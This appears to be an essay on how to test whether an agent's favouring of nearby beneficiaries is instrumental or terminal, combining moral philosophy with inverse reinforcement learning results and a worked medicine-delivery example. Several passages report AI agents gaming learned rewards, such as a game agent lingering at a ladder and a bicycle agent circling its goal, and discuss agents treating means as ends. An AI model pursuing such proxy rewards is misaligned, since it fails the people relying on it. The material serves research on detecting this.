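# Behavioral tests for whether an agent's local focus is instrumental or terminal

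## What instrumental and terminal local focus are

An agent has a local focus if it helps near beneficiaries more than far ones, whatever the reason. People and organisations tend to behave this way. Parents feed their own children, doctors treat the patients on their own ward, and a relief agency with a single depot mostly supplies the villages around it. "Near" can mean close in place, by relationship, through a shared group or through familiarity. A beneficiary is often near in one of these ways but far in another, so any claim about local focus has to specify which kind of closeness it concerns.

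An agent's local focus is instrumental if the agent has a wider aim, such as the total welfare of everyone affected, and helps those near it more only because it believes that doing so serves this aim. An agent with terminal partiality gives the welfare of those near it extra weight for its own sake. This is called "terminal" because the chain of reasons ends there. The two kinds of agent act alike as long as helping those near them is also the best way to help everyone. Moral philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about how much ordinary favouritism the instrumental explanation can account for. The distinction may also matter to developers who see an AI agent look after its own users or team and want to know what it would do if that became bad for everyone else.

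### Why an impartial agent would act locally

Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, with each person's happiness counting equally. Critics have long objected that it ignores the special claims of family, friends and benefactors. Sidgwick replied in *Methods of Ethics* that these critics had mistaken a statement about the ultimate goal for a rule of conduct. Bentham's formula that everyone counts for one sets how much each person's happiness is worth, without settling how anyone should distribute their help. If an unequal distribution produces more happiness, an impartial agent should distribute help unequally.

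Much of the case for focusing locally is that people know more about how to help those close to them. Sidgwick observed that affection gives people a strong motive to study what their loved ones need, and that sympathy makes them better at it, so their help fails less often. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, argued that an agent should do what is likely to turn out well, and that people can better predict the results of their actions when those actions affect a small and familiar group.

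Limited power is another reason to focus locally. On Sidgwick's account, most people lack the power as well as the knowledge to do much good for more than a handful of others. Helping those nearby is also often less of a burden on the helper. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) imagines a husband, John, who uses this reasoning to explain his devotion to his wife, Anne. John says that people should help when they are well placed to, that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else does, and that the effort is no great burden because he is fond of her.

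A further reason applies when there are many agents. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, described special duties as "distributed general duties", meaning duties everyone has towards everyone, assigned to particular agents because the work goes better that way. If hundreds of bathers all swim out to one drowning person, they will get in each other's way and several may drown, so beach managers appoint a lifeguard. Hospital patients do better with one doctor each than with an equal share of every doctor's time. Jackson's example is a police squad controlling a large crowd. The officers divide the crowd into sectors and each looks after one, without necessarily caring more about the people in it.

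Sidgwick also argued that families and friends provide one another with services that nobody can easily buy, such as advice in a private crisis, and that people would not keep providing burdensome services without some general expectation of favours in return. A favour to a neighbour therefore helps to sustain an arrangement that benefits many people. He added that most people can feel strongly about only a few others, and that if they suppressed those attachments, their feeling for humanity at large would be, in a phrase he took from Aristotle, "but a watery kindness".

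How much favouritism these reasons justify is an empirical question, and not everyone is convinced that they justify a lot of it. A 2003 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber called Jackson's claims about the moral efficiency of everyone looking after their own "bold". It instead defended special attention to one's family on the grounds that people who did not know which place in society they would occupy would probably prefer a world in which parents love their children to one full of impartial maximisers. This matters for testing because, if the efficiency argument is weaker than its defenders suppose, more of the favouritism seen in daily life must have some other source, whether extra weight on those who are close, habit or mistaken belief.

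Sidgwick and Goodin both accepted that the instrumental case has limits. Sidgwick thought other considerations could outweigh each of his reasons. Goodin went further and concluded that giving priority to compatriots is often wrong, because the existing assignment of people to states works so badly. He held that a refugee whom no state protects becomes the responsibility of all states together. But he did not think every small advantage justifies departing from the arrangement. Bystanders, for example, should leave the lifeguard to her work unless she is plainly incompetent. An impartial agent inside a sensible division of labour may thus keep to its local task even when a single distant case looks a little more urgent, and an observer who ignored the other agents could easily mistake this for partiality.

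### What terminal partiality adds

*Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, a chapter by the philosopher Michael Smith, contains a clean case. Bloggs has $100 to give to either his child or a stranger. The stranger would benefit slightly more from what he would buy than the child would from anything she or he would buy. Bloggs believes this, and believes the consequences are otherwise the same, but he gives the money to his child. Smith concludes that Bloggs cares more about his child than about strangers.

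Because Bloggs believes that the stranger would gain more and that nothing else differs, he cannot appeal to his better knowledge of the child, to a favour the child might return or to the health of the family. Real choices rarely satisfy these stipulations. For example, a father who gives $100 to his own child usually does know more about what the child needs.

Terminal partiality can be weak. Railton writes of commitments in general that "strength is not the same as structure." To value something as an end is, among other things, to find in it a reason for acting that does not depend on some other concern. Such a reason can still be outweighed. Otherwise, as he notes, nobody could be committed to both a spouse and a child for their own sakes, since at most one commitment can prevail when they conflict. Bloggs might well give the $100 to the stranger if the stranger stood to gain ten times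 as much. A description of a partial agent should therefore include how strong its partiality is, and an agent who sometimes favours the far is not necessarily impartial.

### The medicine example

Suppose an agent has one shipment of medicine and must send it to one of two districts. The near district is close to the agent in place and in no other way. A delivery there succeeds with probability 0.9. A delivery to the far district succeeds with probability 0.5, because the road is long and often closed. The shipment holds the same number of doses wherever it goes, each delivered dose does equal good, and nobody else is supplying either district. The agent chooses the near district when

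ω × p(near) × b(near) > p(far) × b(far)

p(near) and p(far) are the agent's estimates of the probability that a shipment to each district arrives. b(near) and b(far) are the good that the shipment does if it arrives, measured by its total contribution to the wider aim. The partiality weight, ω, is how much the agent values a unit of benefit to the near district relative to the same unit in the far one. An impartial agent has an ω of 1, while an agent with an ω of 1.3 values each unit of benefit in the near district 30 per cent more than the same unit in the far one.

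All the reasons in Sidgwick, Jackson and Goodin belong in the p and b terms. Better knowledge and control raise p(near). If the near district's clinic would lend the agent a truck next month, the good the truck does is part of b(near). If a second agency were already supplying the far district, b(far) would be lower, because an extra shipment would add less. Only what remains after counting all such effects belongs in ω. An observer who omits one will misread an instrumental reason as partiality.

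With the numbers above and the good of a delivered shipment set at 1, the impartial agent compares 0.9 with 0.5 and sends the medicine to the near district. The agent with an ω of 1.3 compares 1.17 with 0.5 and does the same. Any agent with an ω above about 0.56 would make this choice, including one that mildly disfavours its neighbours. Watching the agent repeat the choice a thousand times would not narrow this range.

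The same ambiguity can arise in training. Suppose a developer trains an AI agent on many such cases, rewarding it for the doses that reach patients, and the near district is always the better choice. The agent might learn to estimate the odds and benefits and compare the districts on equal terms. It might learn to do this but also put extra weight on the near district, which wouldn't reduce its reward because the weight never changes a choice. Or it might learn no comparison at all, only a tendency to send medicine to the near district. Such a learned tendency, which runs without a fresh calculation of consequences, is called a cached policy. All three agents make the same choices in training and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor any of them. Which one emerges would depend on other factors, such as what the agent had learned before and which solution is easiest to learn.

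People have cached policies too. Railton describes someone who knows that emergencies leave no time for reflection, and so trains himself to help at once. He accepts that he will sometimes do worse than if he had stopped to think, because he can't train a habit that operates only in the right cases. When his prompt help turns out to be misguided, it is because he applied a useful habit in a situation it didn't suit, which doesn't show that he values promptness for its own sake.

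### When the difference matters

Which agent is in charge makes a practical difference only once the far district becomes the better choice. Suppose a flood damages the near road, lowering the chance of a successful delivery there while the chance in the far district stays at 0.5, and the agents know this.

| Chance of delivery to the near district | Impartial agent (ω = 1) | Partial agent (ω = 1.3) | Cached policy |
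|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Near (0.90 against 0.50) | Near (1.17 against 0.50) | Near |
| 0.45 | Far (0.45 against 0.50) | Near (0.585 against 0.50) | Near |
| 0.30 | Far (0.30 against 0.50) | Far (0.39 against 0.50) | Near |

At 0.45, only the impartial agent switches to the far district. At 0.30, the partial agent switches too, because the far district's advantage now outweighs the agent's partiality, and only the cached policy still sends medicine down the damaged road. So a single case in which the far district is better can't separate all three. The cached policy in the table is also very crude, and one that responded to some features of the situation would be harder to recognise.

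Patients in the far district lose out under both kinds of persistence, but not equally. With an ω of 1.3, the partial agent switches once the far option is more than 1.3 times as good, so it gives up at most about 23 per cent of the good it could have done. The crude cached policy has no such limit, and would keep sending shipments to the near district even if the road there closed altogether and none of them arrived.

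### Which aim, and how many motives

Whether an agent's local focus is instrumental depends on the wider aim against which it is measured, so any test has to state that aim beforehand. An official might send medicine only to districts in her own country, and always to the one where it will do the most good. Her choices are impartial with respect to the country's welfare, but they may be strongly partial with respect to the welfare of everyone in the region, unless she is following a division of labour of Goodin's kind. What counts as a benefit matters as much as whose benefit counts. Railton prefers a theory on which solidarity, knowledge and autonomy are good in themselves, alongside happiness. An agent with that outlook could favour a friend because the friendship adds to the total good, and a test that counted only doses or happiness would wrongly attribute the favour to ω.

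Local focus can also be both instrumental and terminal. In the medicine example, the partial agent prefers the near district by a margin of 0.67 (1.17 minus 0.50). Of this, 0.40 comes from the better odds and 0.27 from the extra weight, so its choice is partly instrumental and partly terminal. Sidgwick thought that most human action has several motives, which coexist or alternate rapidly. For example, a man may sincerely wish to help a friend while a vague trust in some return sustains the wish. The mixture can also change over time. In Railton's example, Ned needs money for his family and may come to want it for its own sake. Local focus that is instrumental at first could become terminal in the same way.

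The most awkward case for a tester is Juan, another husband in Railton's examples, who loves his wife Linda for her own sake. They live apart and normally see each other only every other week. Once, when she seems low, he spends a large sum on an extra trip to see her, although he knows the money would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Judged by that choice alone, Juan looks just like Bloggs. Yet Railton supposes that a less devoted Juan might do less good over a lifetime, and that Juan would seek a different sort of life if he came to think his present one was morally indefensible. Railton calls this dependence a "counterfactual condition" and concedes that even a committed person will meet it only imperfectly.

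Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, reject this defence of consequentialist friendship because they think the conditions governing a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is. Their dispute with Railton is about what friendship requires, but Juan's case also poses a more practical problem for someone designing a test. His partiality is terminal when he chooses a trip and conditional on a wider aim when he chooses a way of life, so a test that varies only the choice of trip would detect the partiality and miss the condition.

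## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about an agent's ends

To tell whether an agent's local focus is instrumental or terminal, an observer has to infer the agent's values from its behaviour. Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. They have worked out fairly precisely how much an observer can learn from one environment and how much a second adds, and they have found an ambiguity that no number of environments will remove.

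### Reward and value

Most of this work uses a model called a Markov decision process. It has a set of possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so a reward of 1 counts as γ if it comes one step from now and as γ² if it comes in two. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards.

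Reward is what a state is worth in itself, while value also counts what the state is expected to lead to. In the medicine example, a full depot earns no reward because nobody gets treated there, but it has a high value because every delivery starts from it. An agent whose local focus is instrumental goes to the near district for the value of what this leads to, while a terminally partial agent's reward itself favours that district.

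An agent compares two actions by adding the immediate reward of each to the discounted value of the state likely to follow, and it chooses based only on these sums. An observer who sees the agent prefer the near district can infer that the near district has the larger sum, but not how much of that sum is immediate reward.

### Why one environment is not enough

Some reward functions fit any behaviour at all. If every action earns the same reward, every policy is optimal, whatever the agent does.

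Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured the ambiguity that remains when behaviour is unusually informative. Their agent takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one. The log-odds of its choosing one action over another equal the difference between the two actions' values divided by a constant, λ. An agent behaves like this if its objective includes a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation. The frequency of each choice therefore shows how strong the agent's preference is, which a perfect maximiser's choices would not.

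Even so, the observer can assign any value to each state and still find a reward function that fits the policy perfectly. With n states and k actions, the observer must find n × k rewards. The choice frequencies in each state must add up to 1, so the policy contains only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, and n unknowns remain. With three states and two actions, for example, the observer must work out six rewards from three numbers.

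### Bonuses that change no choice

Some of these alternative reward functions would remain hidden even if the observer could rearrange the whole environment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked what a designer can add to a reward function without changing the optimal policy. Their answer was potential-based shaping. The designer picks any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. For every move from a state s to a next state s′, the designer then adds to the reward

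γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping, which adds a reward for the discounted change in some function of the state, leaves the optimal policies the same whatever the transition probabilities are. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any other change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

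Suppose γ is 0.8, and Φ is 1 in the near district and 0 everywhere else. An agent that drives from the depot to the near district gets a bonus of 0.8. If it drives back one step later, it gets a penalty of 1, which discounts to 0.8 at the time it first set out, so the two cancel. If it stays in the near district forever, it gets a penalty of 0.2 at every step, and these penalties also add up to 0.8 after discounting. The agent therefore chooses exactly as the impartial agent does, going near before the flood and far after it, when going near is worth 0.45 and going far is worth 0.5.

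This agent's reward function includes a bonus for being near, but nobody in the far district is worse off for it, and no change to the roads would reveal it. A test can detect such a bonus only if no penalty cancels it. If the agent got a flat bonus of 0.1 for each trip to the near district and no penalty for leaving, then after the flood it would value a near trip at 0.55 and a far trip at 0.5, and it would keep going to the near district.

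A potential-based bonus is also hard to tell from a belief about future reward. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives such bonuses with one that receives none but starts with estimates of future reward based on the same potential. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad category of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. An agent that receives this kind of bonus for being near and an agent that starts with high estimates of reward in the near district can therefore look alike even while they are still learning.

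### What a second environment adds

Suppose λ is 1 and an agent at the depot chooses the near district 73 per cent of the time. The log-odds are about 1, so the near trip's sum of reward and future value is larger by one point. That point might all be reward for helping the near district, or all future value from a truck that the near clinic will lend the agent next month. Now suppose the clinic has no truck to lend and both trips lead to the same next state, so they have the same future value. If the agent still goes near 73 per cent of the time, the whole point was reward. If it goes near half the time, the whole point was future value, and a figure of 62 per cent would mean an even split.

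Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. An agent's policy in one environment is consistent with a whole family of reward functions. Two environments are "value-distinguishing" if the reward functions their families share differ from one another only by a constant added to every reward. An observer who knows the agent's policies in both environments can then work out the reward function up to that constant. The environments can differ in their transition probabilities, discount factors or both.

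The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The observer must know the transition probabilities, the discount factors, λ and both policies, and learning the policies takes long observation. The agent must choose optimally, in the noisy sense above, in both environments, and the reward for each state and action must be the same in both.

An observer who didn't know λ could still learn something useful about the partiality weight, ω. Cao and colleagues contrast their result with work by Amin and Singh, who did not use the noisy-choice model and recovered rewards up to a scale factor as well as a constant. Not knowing the scale factor or the constant doesn't affect ω, because rescaling or shifting the whole reward function doesn't change how much near benefits count relative to far ones.

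In practice, the environments also have to differ enough. Cao and colleagues note that if the environments are almost the same, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the inferred reward, so a tester would learn very little by making a road slightly bumpier.

### Why the two results do not conflict

Ng and colleagues found reward functions that cannot be distinguished by any change in the transition probabilities, while Cao and colleagues found that two environments can be enough to distinguish reward functions. These results are consistent because the two papers allow the reward to depend on different things.

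In Cao and colleagues' theorem, the reward depends only on the current state and the action, while a shaping bonus also depends on the next state. Within one environment this makes no difference, because an observer can replace the bonus with its average over the possible next states. But that average depends on the transition probabilities, so if the roads change, the shaped reward is no longer the same function of state and action. It is therefore ruled out by the theorem's assumption that the reward stays the same. If the reward is allowed to depend on the next state, the shaped reward can stay the same in both environments, and behaviour won't reveal the bonus in either.

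A change in discounting would reveal it. Suppose the agent gains 0.8 on reaching the near district and loses 1 on leaving. If its discount factor fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the loss would be worth only 0.5 at the outset, so the trip would carry a net bonus of 0.3. After the flood, the agent would then choose the near district, valued at 0.75, over the alternative, valued at 0.5. However, a tester can seldom change an agent's discounting.

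The next state also matters because reward can depend on an action's outcome. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) allow for this and describe all the reward functions consistent with a given policy under two standard models of noisy choice. These functions can differ by potential-based shaping, or in how they divide reward between an action's possible outcomes, provided the average stays the same. For example, one agent might get a reward of 1 if a shipment reaches the near district and nothing if it is lost. Another might get 0.9 for sending a shipment there, whether or not it arrives. While the road is open 90 per cent of the time, both average 0.9 and behave identically. After the flood, the first averages 0.45 and switches to the far district, while the second still averages 0.9 and keeps sending medicine down the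 damaged road.

It is risky to predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its behaviour in an old one. Skalse and Abate proved that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some reward functions that fit all the old behaviour are as far apart in the new environment as their distance measure allows.

In the medicine example, if the agent cares about doses reaching patients, its average reward for "send to the near district" falls when the road floods, which breaks the assumption of a constant reward. The tester should instead treat "doses delivered in the near district" as a state with its own reward. That reward then stays fixed, and only the chance of reaching the state changes. The tester would still have to check that the two environments, described this way, are value-distinguishing.

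Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) made that check easier in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They combined the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments into a single matrix. An observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank (the number of independent equations it contains) is one less than twice the number of states. They gave similar conditions for three or more agents that share a reward.

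They also proved that if the environment includes something that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather, no number of agents or environments will determine the whole reward function. An agent might prefer dry days, but because it can't bring them about, this preference never affects its choices. This gap matters little for a test of local focus, because the tester wants to know ω, not how the agent values things it can't affect.

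Rolland and colleagues also showed that the problem gets easier if the observer assumes that the reward is built from a few features. A test of local focus could assume just two, benefits to the near district and benefits to the far one, so that ω is the only unknown. The test would then count anything else the agent cares about, such as keeping a promise to the near clinic, as part of ω.

### Treating means as ends

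A training process can also mistakenly treat value as reward, producing an agent that pursues as an end something its designers wanted only as a means. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy imagine an AI assistant that sees its user, Alice, choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them better, but look for a healthier ice cream if she would rather have ice cream and chose vegetables for her health.

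They study reward functions that people write down or that systems learn from human choices. They do not study favouritism, so any lesson for local focus is an analogy. Suppose an aid worker helps the near district because help works best there. A system that learned from the worker's choices might, in the same way, acquire a reward for helping the near district.

Marklund and colleagues call the learned or written reward a proxy, r̂. The proxy conflates reward and value if, up to scale and shift,

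r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward, V is the value and β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1.

Their main example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal has a reward of −1, and the terminal goal has a large reward, M. In the first two, the agent can stay or try to move on. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability, ε, so the agent usually spends a long time there. From the instrumental goal it can move straight to the terminal goal, and then it returns to the common state. The best policy is to always try to move, which earns an average reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step.

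If ε is 1/15 and M is 20, the long-run average is about 1.12. The agent spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two. A state's value here is how much better than the long-run average the agent can expect to do from that state, and the table sets the common state's value to 0.

| | True reward | Value | Proxy, β = 0.1 | Proxy, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
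| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.76 | 0.78 | 2.55 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.88 | 19.89 | 19.78 |
| Average per step if the agent always moves | 1.12 | – | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| Average per step if it stays at the instrumental goal | −1 | – | 0.78 | 2.55 |

With a β of 0.1, the agent still earns more proxy reward by moving than by staying. With a β of 0.2, it earns more by stopping at the instrumental goal and staying there forever, which makes its true average reward −1, the worst possible in this environment. The change comes at a β of about 0.13. If M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, a β of just over 0.002 is enough to cause it. Marklund and colleagues proved that, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, the average reward is −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough.

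The harm comes from a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly. If the designer had used V as a potential and added only the change in V from one state to the next, an agent that stayed put would have earned no bonus. The loss is also much worse than the partial agent's loss in the medicine example, which had a fixed limit.

Common methods of learning rewards from human choices are likely to conflate instrumental and terminal goals. They assume that people compare two short clips of behaviour by the total reward in each, but people also consider where each clip is heading. Marklund and colleagues showed that if people do this and each clip lasts a single step, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant.

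Marklund and colleagues also point to cases in practice. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward, and it stayed at the top of a ladder it had to pass to reach a key. An older agent, rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, learned to circle the goal without ever reaching it. Still, the theorem about average reward covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real systems.

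### Goals and planning errors

Every positive result so far assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, and proved that a policy doesn't determine a unique split. One of the paper's reviewers noted in a summary that the possibilities include a planner that optimises the exact opposite of the true reward. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't remove the ambiguity.

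In the medicine example, an agent that has an ω of 1.3 and judges everything correctly makes the same choice in every environment as an impartial agent that always overestimates the good of a near delivery by 30 per cent, because both multiply the near side of the comparison by 1.3. The difference still matters to a developer, because the impartial agent needs better information about the near district, which would not change the partial agent's choices.

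Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a reasonable preference for simple explanations cannot distinguish the true account of an agent's ends and how it pursues them from other accounts that would lead to very bad results if someone acted on them. They concluded that an observer also needs simple "normative" assumptions, which observation alone can't supply.

Inferring an agent's ends from its behaviour requires a model of how the agent chooses, and that model may be wrong. Skalse and Abate found that an observer who uses one standard model of noisy choice can misjudge how noisy the agent is and still rank policies in the right order. Any other mistake in that model can make the ranking wrong, as can any mistake in a model that assumes perfect choice.

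Real agents may depart from these models, for example in how they discount future rewards. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes an agent that divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t, which fits people better than a constant discount factor. Suppose joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a reward of 30. Beforehand, the agent values joining and exercising at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it joins. Once it has joined, it values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so it doesn't exercise. An observer who assumed the agent planned consistently might conclude that it likes paying for memberships. Skalse and Abate proved that, in general, the behaviour of agents that discount in such ways is not enough to identify even the policy that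 is best for them.

A test of local focus therefore has to assume that the agent understands both options, believes what the tester has told it about them, and chooses in line with its aims, without errors that systematically favour the near side. If the agent puts the chance of a near delivery at 0.585 when it is really 0.45, for example, it may send the medicine there even with an ω of exactly 1. Random errors that are equally likely in either direction matter less, since they resemble noise. Evidence for the assumption has to come from somewhere other than the choices themselves. A tester could ask the agent to estimate the chance of delivery on each road before it chooses, although that requires trusting the answer.

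## How to remove the reason for helping those nearby

To distinguish instrumental local focus from terminal partiality, a tester has to create a situation in which helping those nearby no longer serves the agent's wider aim. A counterfactual test compares the agent's choices there with its choices in a matched situation where helping them still serves that aim. If the favouritism disappears, it was probably instrumental. If it persists, the agent may be terminally partial, but it may also be following a cached policy or acting on a mistaken belief.

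The tester starts by stating the wider aim, including what counts as a benefit. In the medicine example, the aim is to do as much good as possible for patients in both districts. The tester then confirms that the agent favours the near district at baseline, over enough choices to rule out chance. Next, the tester lists every way this favouritism could serve the aim. Sidgwick, Jackson and Goodin supply most of the list: better knowledge, more control, less effort for the helper, returned favours, and a division of labour with other helpers. Finally, the tester removes these reasons, one at a time and then together, while keeping everything else the same.

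A tester needs to remove all the instrumental reasons for going near at once, because any one of them may be enough to send an impartial agent there. Suppose that deliveries to both districts succeed with probability 0.8, and that a near delivery does 1 unit of good and a far one does 1.1. In return for a delivery, the near clinic would also lend the agent a truck and storage space, each of which adds 0.25 to the good of going near. An impartial agent goes near, because 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.20 is more than 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. If the tester removes only the truck or only the storage space, the near trip is still worth 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.00, so the agent still goes near and the tester might wrongly call it partial. If the tester removes both, the near trip is worth 0.80 and the agent goes far.

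Five reasons can be present or absent in 32 combinations, so testing them all soon becomes impractical. A plan that needs fewer tests is to remove each reason alone, then remove all of them, and then restore them one at a time to see which are enough on their own.

### Acting for a reason

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) provides a formal basis for this procedure. Under its definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer prefer its action once another action also guaranteed that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow.

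For an agent that goes near when it could have gone far, the definition works as follows. The agent intends the outcomes in a set Y if

U(near) ≤ U(far, with the outcomes in Y fixed as if the agent had gone near)

and no smaller set satisfies the inequality. U is the utility that the agent expects. With both the truck and the storage space on offer, U(near) is 1.20. Guaranteeing the truck alone raises the value of the far trip from 0.88 to 1.08, which isn't enough, but guaranteeing both raises it to 1.28. The agent therefore intends to get both. Requiring the smallest set keeps out side effects, such as a newsletter that Alice receives after giving to charity.

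Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, had already used the smallest-set idea to define which variables an agent intends to affect. The two definitions differ on which specific outcomes the agent intends. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, an agent that intends to affect a variable intends to give it whichever possible value is best for the agent. Ward and colleagues object that this can include outcomes the agent can't influence. For example, an algorithm tries to keep a user watching videos, and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app on, which is the best result for the algorithm but not one it can cause. Ward and colleagues' definition ties intention to particular circumstances and excludes those in which the outcome would have happened anyway. If the government gives the agent a truck in some months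 whatever it does, then the truck isn't a reason for the agent to go near in those months.

Both definitions compare the action with a chosen set of alternatives, and the result depends on which alternatives are chosen. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. A test of local focus should likewise compare sending a shipment nearby with sending one far away, because comparing it with sending nothing would mostly show that the agent wants to treat patients.

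An observer who doesn't know the agent's goals can still apply Ward and colleagues' idea by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. They proved that this behavioural test agrees with their original definition if the agent responds optimally to every change and chooses its action over the alternative only when it expects to do strictly better. In one of their examples, an agent was trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its running.

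Ward and colleagues' definition doesn't separate means from ends. Under it, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans as well as the coffee. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) separate the two by cutting off a variable's effects and checking whether the agent still responds to changes in how that variable behaves. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses between two squares, one of which probably holds cheese, and sometimes slips the wrong way. The mouse adapts to changes in how slippery the ice is, but it would stop adapting if its position no longer affected whether it got cheese, so its position matters to it only as a means.

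The same test works for the truck, since a tester can make it useless for future deliveries and see whether the agent still tries to get it. The test doesn't work for the near patients' health, because no experiment can separate their health from the wider aim of total welfare. Even an impartial agent values their health for its own sake, so the tester has to find out whether the agent values it more than the same benefit in the far district.

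The agent also has to know about the change. Kenton and colleagues note that a thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known. They say the same of most policies learned by trial and error, which stay fixed once training ends. A developer could retrain such an agent after the flood, but if the training rewarded total doses delivered, it might remove real partiality along with the habit. Language models are easier to test in this respect because they can respond to new information in a prompt.

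Results also depend on how the tester models the situation. Kenton and colleagues' method relies on "mechanism" variables, which set how the other variables behave. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) argues that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism, so their method can find an agent in one version of a causal model and none in an equivalent version. A tester can't avoid this problem entirely, but can write down the model and its predictions before seeing any of the agent's choices.

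### Equal information and control

The most direct manipulation removes the near district's advantage in knowledge and control. In the medicine example, a courier takes the shipment to either district with a 0.7 chance of success. The two clinics send equally detailed and recent reports, and both orders take the agent the same effort. An impartial agent values both options at 0.7, so it has no reason to prefer either. An agent with an ω of 1.3 values the near option at 0.91 and the far one at 0.7, so it chooses the near district. The cached policy also chooses the near district.

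The main weakness is that the agent keeps its prior beliefs. It may have dealt with the near clinic for years and trust its reports more, and that trust can look like partiality. The tester could avoid this by inventing two districts, but then "near" might be only a label, and an agent that is partial to real neighbours might not care about invented ones.

### Better results in the far district

A stronger manipulation gives the agent a reason to go far, rather than only removing its reason to go near, as equal terms do. Suppose the courier is equally reliable on both routes, but an outbreak means that each dose does more good in the far district. As with the flooded road, the tester needs at least two versions to distinguish the impartial agent, the partial agent and the cached policy. If a far dose does 1.1 times as much good as a near one, only the impartial agent goes far. If it does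 twice as much good, the partial agent goes far too, and only the cached policy still goes near. The tester could also estimate ω by using a finer series of ratios.

However, a small advantage disappears if the agent thinks the outbreak reports exaggerate by 10 per cent. The agent may also assume that other agencies will respond to the outbreak and that its own job is to keep supplying its usual patients, like Goodin's bathers leaving the rescue to the lifeguard. The scenario should specify that nobody else can help either district.

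An agent might switch in response to an outbreak because it has learned to respond to emergencies, without comparing benefits. To help detect this, the test could vary why helping farther away does more good, using an outbreak in one version, a better road in another and a larger shipment in a third. An agent that follows the wider aim should respond to all three.

### A fixed total

Another approach is to fix the total benefit so that the agent can change only who receives it. Suppose the agent has 100 doses to divide among districts. All the doses will arrive, each will treat one patient, and each district has more than 100 equally ill patients. The doses will treat 100 patients however the agent divides them.

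This leaves an impartial agent indifferent, because it aims to do the most good in total and every division does the same amount. It might send 50 doses to each district, toss a coin, or send everything to the near district because that district came first on the form, so shipments to the near district would be poor evidence of partiality. The formal results avoid this problem by assumption. Kenton and colleagues, for example, assume that an agent always chooses between equally good policies in the same order. A real agent may break ties in favour of those nearby out of habit.

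The test must therefore make helping the near district slightly less effective. Suppose 5 doses in every 100 spoil on the near route. An impartial agent can then treat 95 patients in the near district or 100 in the far one, so it sends every dose to the far district. A partial agent that counts each nearby patient as 1.3 values the near option at 1.3 × 95 = 123.5 and the far option at 100, so it sends every dose to the near district. The same loss would break the tie when information and control are equal.

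A smaller loss from helping those nearby lets the test detect weaker partiality. With 5 per cent spoilage, any agent with an ω above about 1.05 still helps those nearby. At 25 per cent, the threshold is about 1.33, so even the agent with an ω of 1.3 would switch and look impartial. But if the loss is tiny, the agent may overlook it or doubt that it is real.

A fixed total is also hard to arrange, because clinics usually treat their sickest patients first. The first 50 doses in a district therefore do more good than the next 50, and an impartial agent would want to split the shipment. An agent that values equality might split it even when all the doses do equal good. The tester can detect a preference for splitting by letting the agent divide the doses freely, whereas an all-or-nothing choice would hide it. Once the near route carries a penalty, the total is no longer quite fixed, so the manipulation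 becomes a mild version of making far help better. It still differs in that every dose for the near patients visibly comes out of the far patients' share.

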